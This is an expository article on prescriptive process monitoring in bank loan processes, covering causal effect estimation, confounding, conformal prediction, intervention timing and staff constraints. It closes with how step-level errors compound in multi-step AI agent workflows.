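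Dasht Bozorgi, Dumas and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Treat Business Processes*, use a common division of cases into four groups. "Persuadables" sign only if the bank calls, "sure things" sign either way, "lost causes" never sign, and "do not disturbs" sign only if the bank doesn't call. We can't tell which group a customer belongs to from the effect of the call. If calling raises the signing rate by 20 percentage points, it could be persuading 20 customers in 100 and putting off nobody, or persuading 30 and putting off 10. We can't tell which from any log, because each customer either got the call or didn't, so we never see both outcomes for the same customer.

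Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues also use conformal prediction to recognise lost causes and sure things, treating a case as a lost cause if its prediction set contains only "failure". This again confuses the likely outcome with the effect of intervening. Suppose 5 of 100 similar customers got a second offer and all 5 signed, while none of the other 95 did. A model would correctly predict failure with 95% probability, and the conformal set could well contain only "failure", even though the second offer worked every time. The high probability of failure mostly reflects how rarely the bank made a second offer.

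### Confounding and overlap

Comparing past customers who got a call with those who didn't is unreliable because employees choose whom to call. In an invented log of 1,000 customers, employees mostly called the ones they were worried about.

| Customers | Signed after a call | Signed without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Employees were worried | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Employees were not worried | 80 of 100 (80%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
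| All | 240 of 500 (48%) | 330 of 500 (66%) |

The call helped in both groups, by 10 and 5 points, but overall it seems to lower the rate by 18 points. This is *confounding*, in which something that influences the choice of action also influences the outcome. The UWV data contain a real example. Of the customers who clicked a link in the email to read more, 10.9% had an overpayment the next month, compared with 6.2% of those who opened the email but didn't click. The web page may not have caused this difference, because about three quarters of those who clicked had other income, which makes the form harder to fill in, and half had been overpaid before.

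If the log records what worried the employees, an analyst can compare customers within each group, as in the table. The analyst can't do this if the worry came from something the log doesn't record, such as a customer's tone on the phone. More data won't help, because a larger log only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate.

Customers in the Dutch loan logs who receive several offers accept more often, but the offers may not be the cause. A customer who is still negotiating in the third week is probably keen on the loan, and one who cancels on day three never gets the chance of a second offer. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues treat second offers as an intervention because of this correlation. Shoush and Dumas estimate the effect of the same intervention, as does *When to intervene?*, which does so as part of a policy that also accounts for prediction uncertainty and staff limits. De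 Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimBank* that nobody outside these studies has confirmed that second offers cause acceptance.

The log must also contain similar cases with and without the intervention, a condition called *overlap* or *positivity*. If the bank has always called car-loan customers after ten days of silence, it cannot learn from its log what happens without the call. A model will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other loans, but the bank cannot tell this from the number alone. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026), a research agenda, therefore argues that process systems should show the causal support for a specified action and be able to refuse when the log cannot justify it. A simple version would give separate counts of similar past cases with and without a call. If those counts are 1 and 11, the bank has almost no evidence about the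 call's effect, however good its forecasts are.

Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that "a call" means roughly the same thing each time, which is doubtful if staff make some calls to chase documents and others to renegotiate the interest rate. The second is that calling one customer doesn't affect another, which is false when both compete for the same loan officer's time.

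### Estimates and their intervals

A simple estimator, the *S-learner*, uses one model to predict the outcome, with the call as one of the inputs. The analyst runs the model twice for the same customer, with and without the call, and takes the difference as the estimated effect. If the call affects the outcome much less than the other inputs do, the model may barely use it, which puts the estimate near zero. A *T-learner* avoids this by using one model for customers who got a call and another for those who didn't, but it performs poorly when either group is small.

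A *causal forest* estimates the effect directly. Its trees split past cases into groups with different estimated effects, rather than different outcomes as in an ordinary decision tree. Each tree uses one part of its data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, because using the same data for both would make chance differences look real. For a new customer, the forest weights past cases by how often they share a leaf with that customer, as a quantile regression forest does. The estimated effect is the weighted success rate of the cases with a call minus that of the cases without one. The variation between trees grown on different samples of the log gives a confidence interval.

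The interval is for the average effect among similar customers, and it assumes no hidden confounding. Even without confounding, the estimates can be poor. Athey and colleagues had randomised data on tens of thousands of students and used a forest of 3,000 trees, but their estimates exaggerated how much the effect differed between students, with calibration slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. If the forest put two students' effects 10 points apart, the real gap was about 6 to 8 points on average. The researchers warn that the theory behind the intervals is often a useful guide only for very large samples. They used the estimates only to rank students, then measured the average effect in groups of students whose outcomes were not used in the ranking. A bank with a log of similar size and no randomisation should expect worse estimates.

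The best rule for the students used a much simpler model, which predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumes that the reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, a chance of 5% rises to 7.3%, 50% rises to 60%, and 95% rises to 96.6%, so students in the middle gain most. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) describes a similar choice model, in which a nudge has little influence on people who already lean strongly one way. Under such assumptions, a plain prediction can rank cases by effect, even for an intervention the bank has never tried. But the bank has to guess how the effect varies with the predicted probability. If calls work only on customers who misread their monthly cost, the prediction may not identify them, because they could have any predicted probability.

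### When the interval includes zero

An intervention can be worthwhile even if the interval for its effect includes zero. It pays for itself if the effect exceeds its cost divided by the value of a good outcome. If a signed loan is worth €400, an email costing €0.40 has to raise the chance of signing by more than 0.1 percentage points, and a second offer costing €100 has to raise it by more than 25. If the estimated effect of the email is 2 points, with an interval from −1 to 5, the bank can reasonably send it, because most of the interval lies above the break-even point and the possible loss is small.

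Suppose the estimate for the second offer is 30 points, with an interval from −5 to 65. At 30 points, the offer earns €20 per customer. But if second offers raise signing by 10 points on average and the forest exaggerates differences as it did for the students, with a slope of 0.7, the corrected estimate is 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24 points, and the offer loses money. A bank that picks the customers with the highest estimates will also tend to pick those whose estimates chance has inflated. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues argue that a cheap intervention can go ahead without certainty about its effect, while an expensive one cannot. An interval like this should block automatic action when the intervention is costly, hard to undo or possibly harmful to the customer. It should also block action when it is wide because the log has hardly any cases with one of the two actions, since the point estimate is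 then mostly extrapolation.

Blocking the action for good also has a drawback, because the bank never learns whether it works. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 40% chance that its €10 call raises signing by 5 points, worth €20 per call, and a 60% chance that it does nothing. Each call then loses €2 on average, so the bank shouldn't call just to win more signings. But if it expects 20,000 such customers, it could test the call on a random 2,000 of the first 4,000, at an expected loss of €4,000. About half of these customers sign without a call, so comparing the two groups would correctly show whether the call works about 94% of the time. Acting on the result for the remaining 16,000 would earn about €55,000 on average. With only 5,000 customers in total, the same trial would lose money. It would also be pointless if no plausible result could change the decision.

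Although randomising calls is fairly harmless, randomising who gets a loan can harm people, which is one reason researchers try to learn from existing logs instead.

### Testing a policy on outcomes nobody recorded

A bank can't check a recommendation against its log the way it can check a forecast. If a new policy would have called a customer and the bank didn't, the log doesn't show what would have happened after a call. If the bank chose half its customers at random to call, an analyst can estimate the new policy's results by keeping only the customers whose treatment matched it and counting each of them twice. In an ordinary log, the chance of a call varies and may be close to zero for some customers. The analyst then has to weight each matching customer by the inverse of the chance of the treatment they received, which can give a few customers very large weights.

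SimBank avoids the problem by simulating a fictional bank's loan process, with loops and parallel steps modelled on the Dutch logs. Researchers can run the same customer through every possible action and compare the profits. De Moor and colleagues trained two standard methods, an S-learner and deep Q-learning, on 100,000 simulated cases and tested them on 10,000. Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The table shows the change in profit compared with the bank's own rules, averaged over five runs, using data in which actions were chosen at random.

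| Decision | Random choice | S-learner | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard or priority procedure | −20.9% | +44.5% | +32.3% |
| Interest rate of 7%, 8% or 9% | −29.7% | +14.4% | +13.1% |
| When to contact headquarters | −23.5% | +69.1% | +76.6% |

The size of these gains depends on how bad the researchers made the bank's rules, so it is weak evidence of what a real bank would gain. The comparison between data sets is more useful. SimBank has a setting for the share of training cases that follow the bank's rules instead of a random choice. The S-learner's results stayed about the same until that share passed 95%, so 5,000 random decisions among 100,000 were enough. At 99.9%, with 100 random decisions, its gain for the headquarters decision fell to 5.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero given the standard deviation of 37.5 points between runs.

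The bank's rules in SimBank depend on attributes that the log records, so the setting mostly tests a lack of overlap. It doesn't test what happens when employees act on information missing from the log, which may be the bigger problem in practice.

Researchers can also use SimBank to check evaluation methods. For real logs, they have often relied on RealCause, a neural network trained on the log to generate the missing outcomes. De Moor and colleagues compared RealCause's estimates with the true values at the 99.9% setting.

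| Policy for contacting headquarters | True gain | Gain estimated by RealCause |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −23.5% | +9.1% |
| S-learner | +5.3% | −0.8% |
| S-learner trained on outcomes from RealCause | +19.8% | +224.9% |

RealCause ranked random choice above the S-learner and greatly overrated the policy trained on its own outcomes. This casts doubt on earlier results, including those of Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues, who found that programs given a causal forest's interval for the effect in each case earned more on two Dutch loan logs than programs given only predictions. Theirs is one of the few designs that use uncertainty about the effect to make decisions, but RealCause generated the outcomes both for training and for measuring the gain. The experiment therefore can't establish the advantage, though it may be real and is consistent with the student results.

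*ProCause* (De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt, 2025) is an attempt to build a better generator than RealCause. RealCause uses a single architecture, TARNet, whose first layers learn from all cases and whose later layers split by action. It also summarises each prefix in a way that can lose the order of events. ProCause adds S-learners, T-learners, an average of all three designs, and networks that process events in sequence. The researchers trained each version on 10,000 SimBank cases and used it to evaluate seven policies on 1,000 others, with 50 simulated outcomes per case and policy. The average of the three designs was the most reliable overall. TARNet ranked the policies well for the interest-rate decision but generally did poorly for the decision about when to contact headquarters. Even ProCause's rankings for that second decision agreed only weakly with the true ones, which is a serious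 limitation because timing is a large part of most process interventions.

On the real loan logs, De Moor and colleagues could check only whether generated outcomes resembled recorded ones. They consider the outcomes realistic because at least one of two versions passed each statistical test, but on the 2017 log neither version passed them all. Even a generator that passed every test and reproduced every recorded outcome could be wrong about the actions the bank didn't take. ProCause's 50 outcomes per case represent chance in the process. Disagreement among its three designs about a case would be a useful sign of epistemic uncertainty, but averaging their results hides it.

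### Sequences of interventions

A call may be useful mainly because of what the bank can do after it. Suppose that after a call, a second offer raises the chance of signing from 50% to 70%, because the employee now knows what the customer wants. Without a call, a second offer raises it only from 45% to 50%. In the past, the bank made second offers to one customer in ten. A model that estimates the effect of the call alone averages over those past cases, which gives 52% with a call and 45.5% without, a gain of 6.5 points. If the bank makes the second offer whenever it helps, the chances are 70% and 50%, so the call adds 20 points.

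*SCOPE* (De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) estimates such sequences by working backwards. It first learns the best action at the last decision point. It then adjusts the outcome of each past case to what it would probably have been with that action, uses the adjusted outcomes to learn the decision before, and repeats this back to the first decision. Each adjustment adds to the actual outcome the estimated difference between the best action and the one taken. If a customer got a call but no second offer and didn't sign, her outcome changes from 0 to 0.2, because the offer would have added an estimated 20 points.

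The researchers tested SCOPE on two linked SimBank decisions and on a new simulator, SimBPIC17, built from the 2017 loan log. In SimBPIC17, the bank decides two to six times per case whether to call about missing documents or wait. A call speeds up the case, which makes the next call less useful. SCOPE did better than separate models for each decision in nearly all settings, and its lead grew with the number of decisions. The clearest exception was the hardest setting, where 99% of the 1,000 training cases followed the bank's rules. Reinforcement learning on a simplified model of the process generally did worst. SCOPE also fell further short of the best possible result as the number of decisions grew, because errors in its estimates for later decisions carry over into its estimates for earlier ones.

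SCOPE recommends whichever action has the best estimate, whether it leads by 20 points or by 0.1, and gives no interval for the difference. The reported spread comes from ten training runs with different random seeds, so it measures how stable the training is, not how much the recommendation would change with another year's log. A bank could roughly estimate that change by training SCOPE on 50 resampled versions of its log and counting how many of the resulting models recommend the call. If 48 do, acting may be justified, but if only 27 do, the system should wait or escalate. Hidden confounding would bias all 50 models in the same way, so the bank would still need to randomise some of its calls to find out whether they work.

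## Should the system act now or wait?

Even if a second offer works, the bank has to decide when to make it. If it does so on day 3, many of the customers who get one would have signed the original offer anyway, but if it waits until day 25, many of those it could have persuaded will have borrowed elsewhere. Each new event or day of silence usually makes it clearer how a case will end but leaves less time for an intervention to work.

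### What a week of waiting is worth

Suppose 100 customers have been silent for ten days. Forty will sign within a week without a second offer, 30 will sign only if they get one, and 30 have already borrowed elsewhere. The bank can't tell the three groups apart. A second offer costs €100 and a signed loan earns €400. If the bank waits a week, 6 of the 30 customers who need a second offer will lose interest.

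| | Offer today | Offer in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Second offers made | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of the offers | €10,000 | €6,000 |
| Extra loans | 30 | 24 |
| Value of the extra loans | €12,000 | €9,600 |
| Gain | €2,000 | €3,600 |

Waiting is better because it saves €4,000 on offers to customers who would have signed anyway and loses only €2,400 in loans. If more than 10 persuadable customers lost interest, the bank should make the offers today. If a €10 call worked as well as the offer, the bank should call at once, because waiting would save only €400, the value of one loan.

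Mathematicians call this a *stopping problem*. At each time t, the bank compares the expected gain from intervening now, gₜ, with the expected value of leaving the decision open:

Vₜ = max(gₜ, E[Vₜ₊₁]).

At the deadline, the bank can only intervene or do nothing, so the value is the larger of the gain from intervening and zero. The bank works backwards from there, as De Moor and colleagues' SCOPE method does for sequences of interventions.

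In this formula, the value of waiting a week is 0.6 × €60 = €36 per customer, compared with €20 from acting today. By then, 40 of the 100 customers will have signed, and the bank won't make them a second offer. Offers to the other 60 would gain €60 each on average. It is easy to get the average wrong by including the €100 that a second offer would lose on each customer who has signed. That would give a loss of €4 per customer and make waiting look worse than acting today.

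Waiting is useful only if the prediction might change enough to change the decision. With a well-calibrated model, nobody can know in advance which way the prediction will move. If a customer has a 60% chance of not signing, next week's figure might be 90% or 30% with equal probability, which still averages 60%. Uncertainty does fall on average, from an entropy of 0.97 bits for the 60% prediction to a mean of 0.68 bits for the other two. Even so, waiting has no benefit if nothing the customer might do next week would change the bank's decision.

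### Alarms with costs attached

Early methods used a threshold to choose the moment. Teinemaa and colleagues proposed alarm-based prescriptive process monitoring in 2018, and Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues developed it further in *Fire now, fire later* (2022). *Prescriptive Process Monitoring* lists what their policies take into account: the predicted probability p of a bad outcome, the costs of the intervention (c_in) and of the bad outcome (c_out), a compensation cost for intervening unnecessarily (c_comp), and the share e of bad outcomes that the intervention prevents. An alarm is worthwhile when

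p × e × c_out > c_in + (1 − p) × c_comp.

Suppose a lost loan costs the bank €400, a second offer costs €100 and prevents half of the losses, and an unnecessary offer costs another €50 because its terms are worse for the bank. The system should raise an alarm when the probability of losing the loan exceeds 60%. If an offer made later in the case prevents only 30% of losses, the threshold rises to 88%. A single threshold for the whole case would be too high early on or too low later.

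Some alarm policies also require the probability to stay above the threshold for several events in a row. If the probability is 72%, 55%, 74% and 78% over four events, a rule that requires two consecutive values above 70% raises the alarm at the fourth event instead of the first. This avoids reacting to a brief spike, but the delay is the same whether the customer has a month left to decide or a day.

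Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues set the threshold by trying many values on part of the event log and keeping the most profitable one. This partly accounts for the value of waiting, since cases usually reach a higher threshold later. But a threshold on the probability of failure can't separate customers whom the offer would persuade from those who would leave even with the offer.

### Acting early when the models agree

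Metzger, Kley and Palm (2020) replaced the fixed threshold with a reinforcement-learning program that learns while the process runs. The program gets the predicted outcome and an estimate of its reliability, based on an ensemble of neural networks. Metzger and Kley returned to the conflict between accuracy and earliness in 2023, with Rothweiler and Pohl.

A reliability estimate can ease that conflict because some early predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose predictions after the fifth event are right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time in the third of cases where the models agree. The system can act early in those cases and wait in the others, where only 60% of predictions are right. Acting after the fifth event in every case would lead to many mistakes, while always waiting until the fifteenth would delay action even when the models agree early.

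A simple measure of reliability is the share of models that predict the same outcome. This can be misleading. If three models give failure probabilities of 51%, 52% and 53%, they all predict failure, so the measure shows full agreement even though failure is only slightly more likely than success. The program therefore needs the probability as well.

Shoush and Dumas (2022), in *Intervening With Confidence*, object that these reliability estimates come without guarantees and that nobody can explain the learned policy to a business user. Because the program learns online, it also makes its early mistakes on real customers. Neither the alarm methods nor Metzger's accounted for limits on staff time.

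### Choosing among cases when staff are short

*When to intervene?* combines the timing decision with limited staff. After each event, the method works as follows:

1. It keeps cases with a failure probability above 50% and a positive estimated intervention effect. One version also requires the total entropy to be below a limit.
2. It finds past prefixes that resemble the current case after its next event, and averages their failure probabilities, effects and entropies. Closer and more frequent matches get more weight.
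3. It calculates the gain from intervening now and after the next event.
4. It ranks the cases and assigns a free employee to the best one. The employee is then unavailable for a set time.

The gain from intervening is the expected cost without the intervention, p × c_out, minus the expected cost with it, (p − τ) × c_out + c_in, where τ is the estimated reduction in the probability of failure. This simplifies to τ × c_out − c_in, so the failure probability p cancels out. With the study's costs of 20 for a bad outcome (c_out) and 1 for the intervention (c_in), an offer lowers the expected cost if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

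The prediction therefore matters only in the filter, where it can exclude the best cases. Suppose an offer would cut one customer's risk of failure from 45% to 15%, for a gain of 5, and another's from 90% to 80%, for a gain of 1. Only the second customer passes the 50% filter. The entropy limit makes this worse, since it removes everyone whose risk is below about 79%. Athey and colleagues found that reminders were most helpful to students with a middling chance of applying, and the filter would remove customers like them.

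To rank the remaining cases, the method subtracts the expected benefit of waiting from the gain now. The paper gives this example:

| Case | Gain now | Gain after the next event | Gain now minus benefit of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 12 | 7 − 5 = 2 | Wait |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Act |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Neutral |

If an employee is free now and again after the next event, a system that maximizes only the immediate gain would help case A first and then B, for a total gain of 7 + 1 = 8. Helping B first and then A would give a total gain of 5 + 12 = 17.

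The formula doesn't always find the better order. Suppose case X gains 10 now and 9 later, and case Y gains 6 now and 3 later. Their scores are 11 and 9, so the formula puts X first, for a total gain of 13. If someone will be free later, the opposite order is better and gains 15, because X loses little by waiting. If nobody will be free later, X is the right choice. The formula is a compromise between these two situations, and a bank that knows when its staff will be free can do better by planning around those times.

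The method also averages the future scores before deciding, which is why the value of waiting was −€4 instead of €36 in the earlier example. It looks ahead by one event, which could come in a minute or in three weeks. A silent customer produces no events, so a system that recalculates only after new events would never reconsider her case. A bank would have to add timed checks, for instance every three days.

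*When to intervene?* tested the method on the 2017 loan log with one, two or ten employees available. The oldest 60% of cases were used for training, the next 20% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. The baselines used only the prediction and the estimated effect in the current state. The paper plots the gains as curves but gives no figures. Adding the entropy limit improved the gain only when available resources exceeded 80%. Ranking by the gain adjusted for waiting improved it much more.

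The researchers also tried using uncertainty more directly for timing, with the system acting only if it predicted that the model would be less certain after the next event. This was generally worse than using the adjusted gain alone, although it could do better when less than 10% of resources were available. The result isn't surprising, because a well-calibrated model's uncertainty should fall on average as events arrive, so a predicted rise may well come from noise in the method's averages.

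A more serious problem is how the study defines the intervention. It labels each case by how many offers the customer received in total, and gives every prefix of that case the same label. If a customer got her second offer on day 20, her day 5 prefix counts as treated. The estimated effects on day 5 and day 20 are therefore both effects of getting a second offer at some point. The ranking depends on what the bank would lose by delaying the offer, but the difference between these two estimates doesn't show that.

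The evaluation also assumes that the estimated effects are accurate. If a policy picks customers for whom the model has overestimated the effect, the evaluation overstates the bank's gains.

### Filtering by conformal sets

*Intervening With Confidence* replaces the entropy limit with conformal prediction. The system intervenes only if the failure probability is above 50%, the estimated effect is positive, and the conformal set contains only "failure".

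With two possible outcomes, the basic version of this method amounts to a probability threshold, so it adds no new information. With an error threshold of 0.7, "failure" is the only label in the set when its probability is above 70%. With an error threshold of 0.4, it is the only label when its probability is at least 60%. The filter is the same as a plain 50% threshold when the error threshold is exactly 0.5, and stricter otherwise.

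Shoush and Dumas chose the target coverage that put the most cases in "failure"-only sets. For the basic method, the number of such cases is largest when the error threshold is 0.5, so this choice makes the conformal filter behave more like the plain one. It also lowers the guarantee to roughly the model's accuracy, since an error below 0.5 means only that the model favoured the correct outcome. They chose 60% coverage on a 2012 loan log and 80% on the 2017 log. For another version, called adaptive, they chose 10% on both, which is a very weak guarantee.

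They compared three conformal methods with policies based on predictions alone, predictions with an entropy limit, and both of these combined with estimated effects. The costs were again 20 and 1, and the results again appear as curves. On the 2012 log, all three conformal methods increased the total gain, especially when staff were scarce. With plenty of staff, the policies without conformal sets also did well. On the 2017 log, the adaptive method had a higher gain, but the other two had about the same gain as the policies without conformal sets when staff were scarce.

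All the conformal methods did better on another measure, the share of interventions that went to cases that ended badly. That measure rewards accurate forecasts, so a bank could get a perfect score by making offers only to customers who had already borrowed elsewhere.

### What happens when the thresholds are tuned

If these filters mostly act as stricter thresholds, their advantage should shrink when a bank tunes the ordinary threshold too. Shoush's doctoral thesis, *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Uncertainty and Resource Constraints* (2025), makes this comparison on the same two loan logs, without staff limits. It tested three policies and varied the cost of an intervention from 10% to 100% of the value of a good outcome. One policy used only the predicted probability, another added a conformal set, and the strictest also used an entropy limit. The table shows total gains in thousands.

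| Log and cost of an intervention | Thresholds | Prediction only | With conformal set | With conformal set and entropy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, 10% | Default | 65.6 | 62.0 | 45.6 |
| 2012, 10% | Tuned | 67.7 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| 2017, 10% | Default | 36.7 | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| 2017, 10% | Tuned | 109.5 | 109.3 | 109.3 |
| 2017, 100% | Default | −59.9 | −18.2 | −1.1 |
| 2017, 100% | Tuned | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

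With default thresholds, the uncertainty filters reduced losses when interventions were expensive, but gave up most of the gain on the 2017 log when interventions were cheap. After tuning, the three policies performed almost equally at both extremes of cost on the 2017 log. On the 2012 log, they performed almost equally at a cost of 10%, but at 100% the prediction-only policy lost 32,900 and each of the others lost 24,300. At a cost of 10%, each policy made about 6,300 interventions on the 2017 log, up from 2,100, 626 and 38 before tuning. At that cost, the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty measure.

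Extra conditions also made tuning more likely to go wrong. At a cost of 30% on the 2017 log, the two simpler policies earned more than 45,000 after tuning, while the strictest earned 200. Shoush tuned each policy with 50 trials, which may have been too few to find good settings for three thresholds at once.

Shoush reports that the filters made interventions more likely to turn a failure into a good outcome. On the 2012 log, the success rates with default thresholds were 63%, 64% and 63%, a negligible difference. On the 2017 log, the reported rates were 24% for the prediction-only policy and 32% for the other two, but these don't match the policies' gains. A policy breaks even when the cost of an intervention, as a share of the value of a good outcome, equals its success rate. The prediction-only policy earned 4,500 at a cost of 40% and lost 6,200 at 50%, which implies a success rate of about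 44%. The policy with a conformal set broke even at about 42%. By this calculation, the filters reduced the number of interventions without making the remaining ones more successful.

Shoush then added staff limits and compared fifteen policies on the same logs. Policies with one or two conditions tended to earn more than those with three or more. Shoush suggests the complex policies did worse because few past cases met all their conditions. Several of the best policies used the estimated effect or the time left to intervene. Adding a conformal set to the prediction did improve the gain in this test.

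To estimate the time left, he used a survival model, which predicts how long until a case fails. Suppose one loan officer is free and three customers need a second offer. Two are slightly more likely to respond, but the third is about to cancel. The officer should help that customer first and make the other offers later. The model can also give an interval. If it predicts a cancellation in 2.5 to 3.5 days, the bank should plan to act within 2.5 days.

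### An agent that learns when to intervene

Shoush and Dumas (2023, revised 2024) trained a reinforcement-learning agent instead of setting thresholds. After each event in a case, the agent chooses whether to intervene. It gets conformal estimates of the outcome, the intervention effect and the time left, all at 90% confidence, along with the total entropy of the prediction. It also gets the number and share of free employees, the number of open cases and the rate at which new ones arrive. With this information, it could learn to save the last free employee for a more urgent case.

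However, the rewards discourage waiting. A good outcome is worth $60, an intervention costs $30, and using staff well earns another $10. If an employee is free and the intervention would fully work, the agent earns $40 for intervening and loses $70 each time it waits. It would lose $210 by waiting through three events, even if waiting was correct because a later offer would work just as well and the employee was more useful elsewhere.

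The researchers tested the agent on the two loan logs and a log of traffic fines. They trained the prediction models on the oldest half of each log, used the next quarter for conformal calibration, and had the agent learn on the last quarter. They counted gains only after convergence, which they defined as the point after which the gain stays positive until the end of the test. The table shows these gains in thousands of dollars, with and without total entropy among the inputs. Staff use is the share of staff time that the interventions would take up, and ranges from high (at least 90%) to low (between 25% and 50%).

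| Log | Inputs | High staff use | Moderately high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans 2012 | All | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loans 2012 | Without entropy | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Loans 2017 | All | 1.1 | 103.2 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Loans 2017 | Without entropy | 8.3 | 47.8 | 42.2 | 0 |
| Traffic fines | All | 195.4 | 87.1 | 195.1 | 81.2 |
| Traffic fines | Without entropy | 193.0 | 196.8 | 193.0 | 190.2 |

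The agent earned more with entropy in five of the twelve comparisons, more without it in six, and zero either way in one. On the 2012 log, entropy helped when staff were scarce, as one might expect. But on the 2017 log, the agent did much better without it when staff use was highest.

Even the largest advantage for entropy is less convincing than it looks, because the agent with entropy learned faster but didn't earn more per case once it had converged. On the 2017 log at moderately high staff use, the agent with all inputs, including entropy, earned $103,200, compared with $47,800 for the agent without entropy. These totals count only the cases after each agent converged. The first agent converged after 222 cases and the second after 4,933, so the totals cover about 7,630 and 2,920 cases. That is about $13.50 per case with entropy and $16.40 without.

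The reported gains also leave out everything before convergence, including a cost that a bank would have to pay. At high staff use on the 2017 log, the gain for the agent with all inputs is measured only after 7,616 of about 7,850 cases. The researchers acknowledge that the agent failed to reach a stable, profitable policy in that setting. A bank can't know in advance when convergence will happen, because its definition depends on how the gain changes up to the end of the test.

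Shoush and Dumas also compared the agent with two earlier reinforcement-learning methods that ignored staff limits, one by Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues and the 2020 method by Metzger, Kley and Palm. Their agent generally earned more on the loan logs, although one of the earlier methods was competitive on the 2012 log when staff were plentiful. The three methods' results were indistinguishable on the traffic fines.

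Shoush and Dumas conclude that conformal prediction helps the agent converge faster on profitable policies, but their experiments don't isolate that effect. The researchers removed the entropy, removed the time left, or replaced the conformal effect estimate with another type of interval. They never gave the agent the same inputs without conformal calibration. The earlier methods also lacked information about staff, which could explain the agent's advantage over them.

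### Testing the timing itself

The evidence for these methods comes from very few processes. Shoush and Dumas searched a large public archive and earlier studies for logs with both a clear outcome and a plausible intervention, and found only three. Two contain loan applications and the third contains traffic fines. In the traffic log, the intervention is a penalty added to an unpaid fine, which they assume makes people more likely to pay. Drivers who pay promptly never get the penalty, so a comparison of drivers with and without it is heavily confounded.

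All these studies use assumed costs, which strongly affect the results. In the two studies from 2022, preventing a bad outcome was worth 20 times the cost of an intervention, so almost any real effect justified acting. In the reinforcement-learning study, it was worth only twice the cost. Results also differ on when accounting for uncertainty helps. The entropy limit in *When to intervene?* helped when resources were plentiful, while conformal sets on the 2012 log helped most when they were scarce.

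The reinforcement-learning study and the thesis both used RealCause to generate the missing outcomes. In SimBank, RealCause misranked policies for deciding when to contact headquarters, which is the kind of decision these studies are about. Researchers can use simulators such as SimBank to check timing policies against known outcomes, but only for the customer behaviour that the designers built in.

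Shoush lists randomised trials as a direction for future work. The field experiments at UWV and the City University of New York tested whether contacting people helped and whom to contact, so they offer little guidance on when to contact them. To study timing, a bank could randomly assign every customer still silent on day 5 to a call on day 5, 10 or 15, and cancel the call if the customer replied first. It would compare the profit from the three groups, including customers whose calls were cancelled. Leaving them out would make late calls look worse than they are, because the customers still silent on day 15 are the hardest to persuade. If about half of the customers sign, a trial with 1,600 customers per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in the signing rate between two groups.

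## How much of a whole case can run without a person?

A loan application requires many decisions, and one wrong decision can spoil the whole case. Suppose a system handles six steps, from reading the documents to paying out the loan, and gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the system gets every step right in 0.95⁶ = 73.5% of applications. To raise that to 95%, it would need to get each step right about 99.15% of the time.

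### When errors depend on each other

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses a rule that doesn't assume the steps are independent. It multiplies the chance that step one is right by the chance that step two is right given that step one was, and so on. If each of the six steps is right in 95% of all cases, the share of cases with no errors can range from 70%, when no case has more than one error, to 95%, when all the errors fall in the same 5% of cases. The 73.5% for independent steps is near the bottom of this range.

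Dependence between steps changes how errors are spread across applications without changing the total number of errors. At the two extremes, 30 errors in 100 applications affect either 30 applications, with one error each, or only five. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists shared models, data, infrastructure and policies as reasons steps fail together. In lending, if the system misreads an applicant's income, the affordability check, interest rate and contract could all be wrong.

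Differences between cases have a similar effect. Suppose half of all applications are simple, with each step right 99% of the time, and half are difficult, with each step right 80% of the time. The average is 89.5%, which would give 51% flawless cases if every application were alike, but the actual share is 60%. Among cases with no errors in the first five steps, the system gets the sixth step right 94% of the time, because most of the difficult cases have already had an error and are no longer counted.

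It is hard to tell from success rates on longer tasks how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. He later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curves.

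Zhao's remedy is to run each task twice. If the risk is constant within each task, both runs should succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In the loan example, both runs get all six steps right in 48% of cases, and a single run would get twelve steps right equally often. A higher share for the two runs would suggest that the risk rises within a case. In an older release of public test data for AI agents, Zhao found signs of rising risk for five leading models, but the result for a newer release depended on how the testers had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that the two runs fail independently, so a shared outage would distort the result.

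Multiplying the accuracies of single steps can also overestimate how many workflows will succeed. In *Planner-as-Router* (2026), this calculation implied a 43.1% success rate for one set-up, but only 27.8% of workflows succeeded. The paper attributes such gaps to correlated failures along the chain. But if each step's error rate stayed the same, positive correlation would raise the share of workflows with no errors, so the steps probably did worse inside a workflow than alone. The paper calls these figures preliminary and warns of a confound.

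A single weak step can matter more than the number of steps. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested agents on office tasks that span several software systems. The share of tasks still entirely correct was 77.3% after the first subtask, 61.4% after the second and 24.5% after the third. Agents that had made no mistake so far therefore got the second subtask right 79% of the time, but the third only 40%. A bank should measure each step in this way, using only cases that were correct up to that point.

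### Support for a state and for an action

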